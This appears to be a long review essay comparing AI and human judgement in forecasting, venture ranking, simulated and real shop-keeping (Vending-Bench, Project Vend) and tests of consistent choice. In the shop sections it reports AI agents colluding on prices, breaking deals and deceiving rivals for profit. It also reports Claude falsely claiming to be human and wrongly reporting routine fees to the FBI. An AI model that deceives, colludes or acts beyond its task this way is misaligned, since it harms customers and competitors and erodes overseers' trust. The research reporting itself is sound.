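Some superforecasters warned that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by luck. If 20 independent entries each had a 5% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Actual entries resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but the problem is real. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. The institute makes new systems wait 50 days before they join the main table, which reduces the role of luck but does not eliminate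 it.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and a system can score quite well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and for 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Its score of 0.101 therefore partly reflects the judgment of the traders who set those prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

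*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) estimates how much forecasters add to the market price. The institute runs its own simple models with and without that price. Without it, their median index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus, a pseudonymous author, then tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to being reliably better, and each beat the market when tested on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). However, about 90 entries might have been exactly as good as the market, and chance alone would put about two of them that far ahead.

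Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve to be tested on their own because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a fair argument for the superforecasters, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The scores compare the 442 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Dominus mistakenly writes that the entries did worse than the price "they were handed". The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so a forecaster could improve on the price it saw and still fail the test. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored higher than copying the older price would have. The superforecasters beat that score by 4.7 index points and Cassi by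 5.7, though this simpler count makes no allowance for luck.

A market price pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, much as a large team would. The best people and the best machines probably add some information to the price they are given, while most AI systems add none. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no system reliably beats the latest price, but a small improvement would also be hard to detect with so few resolved questions.

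A trader can make money without being more accurate than the market on every question. If prices are right in 95 markets and wrong in five, someone who recognises the five can bet only on those. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June 2026 on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with a market. A developer of Preseen, another company's AI, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the prediction market Kalshi. Such a return is hard to attribute to luck alone, but speed probably explains part of it, because an AI can check hundreds of markets a week and bet on errors before anyone else finds them.

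Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But when an event happens, the Brier score of a 92% forecast is only 0.0064 worse than that of a 100% forecast, so one such success is very weak evidence of greater skill.

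Market prices may not remain a human benchmark for long. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen, who has a commercial interest in the claim, predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets. As AI systems do more of the trading, comparing a machine with the market increasingly means comparing it with other machines.

### Professionals against bots

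The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct test. Ten professionals with strong records, whom it calls Pro Forecasters, answer the same questions as AI systems, or bots. Metaculus then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the Pros gave it)

If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80% and the bots 65%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 79%, they score about −1.25. Metaculus and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, report these averages:

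| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935. The professionals have finished ahead every time, but their leads in 2026 were far too small to rule out luck. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had won every match "by a large margin", but this was before Metaculus published the two close results.

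These matches fit the 2025 claim better than ForecastBench does, because they compare a human team with machines on the same questions at the same time. The individual results are slightly better for people. In the summer match, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The 274 bots had many more chances to reach a top place by luck, although many of them were weak. Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten.

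The bots in these matches usually combine a general-purpose model with extra software. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that models alone, given a standard prompt, would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

### What winning the Metaculus Cup shows

Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

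A rank in a tournament is weak evidence of skill. Fifty questions leave plenty of room for luck, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th partway through the summer. At about that stage, AI systems held five of the top ten places. If ten contenders were equally good and five of them were AI systems, machines would take both of the top places with probability

5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 22%

The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup rewards those who stay close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cup does show that the best bots now compete with very good human forecasters on live questions. Metaculus's results from a year earlier gave little sign of that.

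### Where the machines' advantage comes from

Speed matters more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, because forecasters have a lot to read. Telling the Future says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A person could do either, but few would take the time for one question among fifty.

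Wide reading also makes it practical to calculate base rates, or how often similar events happened in the past. A busy person asked whether a prime minister will lose office within three months may rely on an impression of how secure the government looks. A program can look up hundreds of comparable three-month periods. If prime ministers lost office in 30 of 600, the program starts from 5% and adjusts for current events. Human forecasters use the same method but have time to check fewer cases.

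Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model compares their reasoning and produces a final forecast. Metaculus estimated that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at an earlier date, comparing its forecast with what happened, then changing its instructions and trying again. People can't be retested this way because they can't forget the result. The method fails if the model learned the outcome during training, and instructions that suit old questions may not suit new ones, so results on future events are more convincing than results on past ones.

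It is unclear how much the more elaborate methods contribute. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the summer cup. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Cost may matter more than accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts could all be wrong despite their agreement. But a $10,000 forecast isn't worth buying to decide on a $5,000 donation, so machines no more accurate than superforecasters could still improve many decisions that people now make without any forecast.

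### Where people may still lead

The evidence for parity comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. Some ForecastBench questions concern events ten years away, but few of those have resolved. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, so human skill can extend to longer periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

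Decisions also require conditional forecasts. A government choosing a policy wants to know what would happen with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

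Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about cause. Suppose voters tend to elect the opposition when the economy is already weak. A forecaster could then correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause the weakness. Nobody will observe the economy under the party that lost, which is the same identification problem as in bail decisions. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

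Human and AI forecasters have both tended to underestimate progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These problems are a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten treats this as another in a series of forecasts that were too low. One such miss would be little evidence of bias, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A series of misses in the same direction does suggest a bias, although they may all come from one mistake about how fast AI improves.

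People may also be better at choosing what to ask. In trials by Good Judgment, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or were unclear about what would count as a yes. But the trials were informal, and the company has an interest in finding such faults.

### How much room is left?

If people are already near the limit of how well world events can be predicted, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. Parity in 2026 fits this view, but it would also occur if machines were about to overtake people by a wide margin.

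Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people are near the limit of how well events can be predicted. The study found that the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. If thousands of traders can barely improve on a formula, perhaps little more can be predicted.

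Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues use salary caps and other rules to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable. In the sports data, the best forecasts had Brier scores about 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus, professionals do about 0.13 better, so the world events Metaculus asks about must be easier to predict than football. This rules out a direct comparison with sport, but it doesn't show how much better forecasts could get.

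Alexander estimates how much better than the best people AI could become at forecasting by assuming that its gain over them will match the gains from various earlier advances. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, his three versions of the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. He admits that the calculations are rough and relied partly on AI. He gives a 70% chance that machines will far surpass the best people.

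After the institute adds back the average difficulty, the market scores on ForecastBench are about 0.060 for superforecasters and 0.055 for Cassi, where lower is better. How much of the human shortfall Cassi has removed depends on how far the superforecasters' score is from the best attainable score. If a perfect score of zero were possible, Cassi would have removed about 8% of the shortfall. If the best attainable score were 0.050, it would have removed about half. Nobody has a good estimate of the best attainable score, and Cassi's lead may be luck.

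### Has the prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it has not been decisively tested. No AI system has shown a reliable lead over a trained human team on geopolitical questions, and the professionals were still slightly ahead in the comparison that came closest to being fair. But machines closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, and there is no sign yet that they have stopped improving. The prediction was not that people would stay ahead, and anyone who took it in 2025 as a reason to expect that would have been wrong.

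To clearly refute the claim that human teams forecast near the ceiling, we would need to see the best bots beat a team of professionals on questions about world events over several seasons, by more than better calibration could explain. Scores that stayed level for several years while the underlying models kept improving would be good evidence that people had been near the ceiling. A new superforecaster round would replace the frozen baseline, but it would test the claim about teams only if the superforecasters could work together and update their forecasts.

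The other half of the prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interest, has been tested less. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seriously challenges the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donation tests because people often give to charity willingly. The study therefore doesn't test whether AI is better than people at talking someone into an act that harms them.

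## Business decisions: picking ventures and running a shop

Language models have so far done much better at isolated business judgements than at running a business for months. Running a business differs from answering separate forecasting questions because mistakes carry over. A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock, for example, has less money for the next order.

### Ranking thirty ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public backs new products. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results.

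GPT-5 turned each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out its name, the money raised so far and any comments from backers. Models and people worked from the same summaries:

- Nineteen language models compared every project with every other one, then did so again with the order reversed. That makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Each time, the model wrote a short analysis and picked the project that it expected to raise more. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won.
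- A group of 346 managers from an online research panel shared out the same comparisons, with three for each manager.
- Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects from printed pages, on camera and without any software.

The main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. If d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and there are n projects, then

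rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For example, someone who ranks four projects and swaps only the top two scores 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60 = 0.8. These were some of the results:

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| All managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
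| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Csaszar and colleagues say the best person judged roughly 60% of pairs correctly, which makes the models' lead look larger than it does in their detailed results.

Gemini closed 36% (12 ÷ 33) of the gap between the best investor and a perfect score. But a perfect score may be impossible, because the summaries may leave out factors that affect a campaign's outcome, such as how many followers the founders already have. If nobody could get more than 90% of pairs right from the summaries, Gemini closed 52% (12 ÷ 23) of the gap between the best investor and that limit.

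The rank correlation also gives as much weight to the order of two flops as to the order of a flop and a hit. Two of the projects raised more than $400,000 each, while six raised less than $100. An investor would care most about finding the hits. The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. Eleven of the models scored above 83% on this measure, and the other eight did no better than the best investor.

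### How much the comparison proves

Thirty projects is a small sample. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard of evidence (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of 19 models, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be, just as nobody knew which investor would do best. The average model scored 0.51, only slightly above the best investor.

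Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, this time with only the models and no people. GPT-5 at its high effort setting scored 0.69 and Gemini scored 0.63, so the best models' earlier success was not a fluke.

The human baseline is fairly weak. The investors were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. The managers had evaluated business options before, but not necessarily ones like these. Nobody could discuss the projects with a colleague or look anything up, which people choosing investments can normally do.

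Raising money is also just one part of a venture's success. A company can collect $400,000 from backers and still fail to deliver the product or make a profit.

The paper's project lists allow a test of a very crude rule, which ranks every physical product above every app, website and piece of software and treats projects of the same type as tied. On the original 30 projects, this rule has a rank correlation of about 0.63, because the eight that raised the most were all physical products. Someone who followed it and tossed a coin for ties would put about 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly better than the best investor. On the 26 new projects, the rule's rank correlation is about 0.58.

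This rule relies on hindsight, so it isn't a fair comparison. But it suggests that a large part of the models' advantage could come from one fact about crowdfunding. An investor who had checked which kinds of project usually raise money might have been much harder to beat.

### Do time, memory and reading explain the result?

Csaszar thinks AI outperformed people because it relaxes the limits that make them boundedly rational. In Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, he says that "no human has as much time to think about each project" and that none has read as much as ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary people's time, memory or reading, so it can't show which of them mattered.

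Time probably limited the managers. Each had to read six summaries, or about 3,000 words, which takes 12 minutes at 250 words a minute. The researchers told them to expect a session of about 15 minutes, which left roughly three minutes for the screening questions, three decisions and three written explanations. However, this time pressure came more from the task's design than from human limits, since a real investor can spend a day on a promising venture.

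More reasoning didn't reliably help the models either. GPT-5 scored about the same at different effort settings. A version of xAI's Grok 4 that reasons before answering did far better than one that doesn't, but among the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, the one that doesn't reason first did better.

Memory is a weaker explanation, because each comparison involved only two short summaries that stayed in view. It may have mattered more for the investors, who had to rank 30 projects at once. They might have done better if they had compared two projects at a time and counted wins, as the models did.

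Reading can't be the full explanation, because even the weaker models have processed far more text than any person. Csaszar and colleagues found that a test of broad academic knowledge did not predict which models would rank ventures well, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, did. Models that scored one standard deviation higher on the exam had correlations about 0.08 higher on average. This is only weak evidence that reasoning matters more than knowledge, because there were just 19 models and many were closely related. Anthropic's Claude models did well on most standard tests but came near the bottom at ranking ventures.

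Noise between people, like that between bail judges, may be another cause, because 346 managers each made some of the comparisons, while each model made all 870. Researchers could test this by asking one person to make all 870, but few people would agree to do so.

### The augmentation trap

When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", meaning that adding human judgement can make the result worse once a machine is much better than people at a well-defined task.

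This is easy to explain. Suppose a model and an investor both estimate how much a venture will raise. Their errors are unrelated and neither is biased, but the model's errors have a variance of 1 and the investor's a variance of 4. A plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of

¼ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 1.25

which is worse than the model alone. If the model's estimate gets 80% of the weight and the investor's 20%, the variance is

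0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

which is better than either. The investor's opinion therefore contains useful information, but the plain average gives it too much weight.

The study's methods of combining rankings treated every judge as equally good, so its results show that a firm shouldn't give a weak judge an equal vote, not that human judgement was worthless. Choosing better weights requires a track record for each judge, which few firms keep. With only 30 projects, the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could also be partly luck.

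Csaszar and colleagues warn against using a person as the final filter on a machine's choices, but they didn't test that arrangement. They combined rankings that the model and the investor had made separately. An investor who reads the model's analysis might spot a mistake, or might overrule the model for no good reason, as many judges and doctors do.

### Running a simulated vending machine

A model that ranks ventures makes each comparison afresh, so an error in one doesn't affect the next. Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, removes that protection by putting a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave the model $500 and charged it $2 a day. To make money, it had to:

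1. Search the web for popular products and wholesalers.
2. Order by email, giving the quantities, the delivery address and an account to charge. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies.
3. Wait a few days for the delivery.
4. Tell an assistant program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
5. Reorder before anything ran out.

A formula determined each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs:

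| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person had no experience of the task and played for five hours through a chat window. That run covered 67 simulated days and made about $5 a day. o3-mini's runs lasted roughly 107 days on average and made less than $4 a day, although o3-mini finished with more money than the person. Claude made much more than both, per day and in total. It also detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed.

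Some of Claude's runs went far worse than its average. In the most common failure, a model received an email giving the expected delivery date of its order and acted on the morning of that date as if the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. When the assistant program reported that it had nothing to stock, the model tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of checking again that evening, as a person would have.

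In its shortest run, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 daily fee continued, Claude reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the cause. The models could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could also keep notes. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it reached that limit. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse when they gave it more memory. Relaxing one of a decision-maker's limits therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

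### How mistakes add up

Suppose a job has 200 steps, the chance of getting each one right is 99%, and one mistake anywhere ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So an agent that is nearly always right at each step fails 87% of the time. The calculation changes if it can notice a mistake and repair it before any lasting damage. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of a fatal one at each step falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 − r):

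| Share of mistakes repaired in time | Chance of success over 200 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Half | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Fixing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as raising every step's reliability from 99% to 99.9%. It may be easier, because the agent only has to check its results, not foresee every problem.

Few mistakes in a shop are fatal, so how long they last also matters. Suppose something stops all sales once every 100 days of trading. If the shopkeeper fixes it in a day, the shop trades 99% of the time. If he takes 50 days, it trades 67% of the time. If he never fixes it, sales stop for good after an average of 100 days. In Vending-Bench, Claude's sales stopped for good after an average of 102 days.

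Mistakes are often not independent either. Once Claude mistakenly believed its business had failed, it misread almost everything that followed. A calculation that treats steps as independent can therefore underestimate an agent that learns from its mistakes and overestimate one whose mistakes lead to more.

A few runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread the delivery email and inferred that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

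### A year of trading

The models in the original test are now old. Vending-Bench 2 is a more realistic, year-long simulation with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Recent models make money but remain far below that figure. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of $63,000, but the comparison is rough because competition reduces what each machine can earn.

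Epoch AI takes the estimate to mean that models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. However, $63,000 is what the developers think good play would earn, not a human result, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a human baseline, although perfect play might earn more. The only human result from the original test is $844, earned by one beginner under different rules. Without a comparable human score, nobody can calculate what share of the gap between human and ideal play the models close.

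A higher balance can also reflect worse behaviour. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier versions, which had deceived others to make more money. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no deception in its runs. A shop owner who wanted to stay within the law might prefer Opus 4.8 despite its lower score.

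The final balance also reveals little about why an agent did well or badly, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out. Two agents could both finish with $5,000, one after setting poor prices all year and the other after running the shop well and then losing half its money to a dishonest supplier. They would need different improvements, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Claude's shop

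In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 spend about a month running a real shop, a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Anthropic's messaging system.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes the loss to low prices and discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that employees talked the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

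Other real shops had similar trouble. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents could handle small tasks but were bad at long-term planning, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One tried to sell customers happy-hour credit on terms that amounted to a terrible loan for the shop.

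The second phase of Project Vend went better. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with better tools, and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable, but that people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and that it still made legal errors. Since the models and the tools changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

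Nobody ran the same shops without AI for comparison, so a profit doesn't show that Claude was better or worse than a human shopkeeper. The customers were also unusual, since many worked for the company that made Claude and some enjoyed trying to trick it.

### What the researchers decided in advance

People chose the goal in all these tests. The goal in the venture study was to predict which project would raise more money. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, Claude's instructions for running Anthropic's shop were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A real owner has to decide how much profit matters compared with keeping customers happy or having Sundays off. An employer might want an office shop that loses a little money on snacks.

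The tests also provide little evidence about negotiating with people who adapt. A Kickstarter project doesn't change because someone has predicted how much it will raise. Vending-Bench's wholesalers are simulated, and its competitors are other language models. Anthropic's employees did adapt, and they got some very good bargains, but nobody measured how good their bargains would have been with a human shopkeeper. Csaszar and colleagues point out that the result of a decision such as buying a company depends partly on what the buyer does afterwards.

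Some critics of AI in business strategy argue that the best strategies come from new theories about what might work, and that a model trained on existing text may not produce such theories. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute this. Someone had already invented the modular vacuum cleaner that raised $428,684, and the models only had to predict that people would want it.

Regret doesn't measure this ability either, because it compares a choice only with the options available. Suppose three ventures are worth 2, 5 and 10. One investor picks the best and gets 10, with no regret. Another thinks of a fourth venture worth 30, then picks one of the four at random. She gets (2 + 5 + 10 + 30) ÷ 4 = 11.75 on average, which is more than the first investor gets, even though her average regret is 18.25.

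## Language models on tests of consistent choice

A person's choice between two holidays can't be marked right or wrong the way a forecast can, so economists test such choices for consistency. They ask whether any single set of preferences could explain all of that person's choices. Researchers now give the same tests to language models, which make decisions on a wider range of subjects than any other machine.

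### Two shopping trips

Suppose a woman has $10 a day to spend on coffee and cake. On Monday a coffee costs $1 and a cake $2. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round. She buys these baskets:

| | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on Monday: 2 coffees, 4 cakes | $10 | $8 |
| Bought on Tuesday: 4 coffees, 2 cakes | $8 | $10 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more coffee, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday, though, she turned down Monday's basket, which would also have left her $2. If her tastes didn't change and she always likes having more, no single set of preferences explains both purchases. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for $8 and sell it to her for $10 on the day she wants it, which is a kind of money pump.

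She would have passed the test by buying four coffees and three cakes on Monday, and three coffees and four cakes on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $11 on the other day, so she couldn't have afforded it then.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer loops through many purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all.

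Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which scores the size of a violation. A rejected basket counts as affordable only if it cost less than a given fraction of the budget, and the index is the highest fraction at which no contradiction remains. The woman's rejected baskets each cost 80% of her budget, so she scores 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. Removing one link is enough to break a loop, so if one rejected basket had cost $9.50, she would have scored 0.95, even though she wasted $2 on the other day.

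### GPT's budgets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 budgets of this kind, each with 100 points to divide between two goods at random prices. They did this for four pairs of goods and repeated each set 100 times. They also tested 347 Americans. These are the average efficiency scores:

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
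|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5's shortfall from full consistency was 80% to 97% smaller than people's, though people were already close to consistent. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke the consistency axiom.

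The third column of scores is more worrying. The researchers changed "1 point buys X units" to "1 unit costs Y points", which leaves every budget the same. People became less consistent too, but GPT-3.5's scores fell further. When dividing money between itself and a stranger, it tended to give relatively more to whichever side was more expensive to give to. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model relies on common phrases, such as "50-50 split", when a task is worded in an unfamiliar way.

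GPT-3.5 lacked one human bias. When two outcomes were equally likely, people chose as if the better one had a weight of 62%. The model's choices implied a weight of 51%, close to the 50% that expected utility theory requires.

Later models also score well on the standard version. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores between 0.953 and 1.000 for models from four families (GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen), compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for people in earlier experiments. But that version has only two goods and a couple of dozen budgets, which leaves limited room for contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests that richer tests might catch more, and cites a 2025 finding that choices became much less consistent when researchers told a model to adopt a role such as biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*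 (2026) also concludes that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

### Economics questions with right answers

A model can pass a budget test with any consistent preferences. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each, based on the theory of rational choice. The benchmark divides economic rationality into 64 skills, from simple arithmetic and ignoring money already spent to finding equilibria in games, and has questions for 49 of them. Each question has a grade level, as in school.

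Raman and colleagues tested 14 models. Those with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) didn't reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, the best performer, was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, but no better than guessing from grade 9, where the model must choose the best response to another player's move. Asking models to explain their reasoning generally helped, mostly on the easier questions.

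GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the questions from the researchers' templates, which may have given it an advantage. Checkers found over 98% of a sample of the questions valid, so bad questions don't explain the failures. All 14 models are now several generations old, and current models reason at length before answering, so the grade 9 result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Andrews describes a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Violations were widespread, but models that did more reasoning broke the axioms substantially less.

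### Do a model's preferences fit together?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested for consistency across a much wider range of choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each event.

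They then tried to explain all of a model's answers by giving each event an average value μ and a variance σ²:

chance of picking x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average value is 1 higher than y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts comparisons that weren't used to fit it, the more the model's answers resemble those of an agent with a single ranking.

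The fit improved as models became more capable. The share of triples that formed a loop, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce loops in 25% of triples. The value models gave to a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

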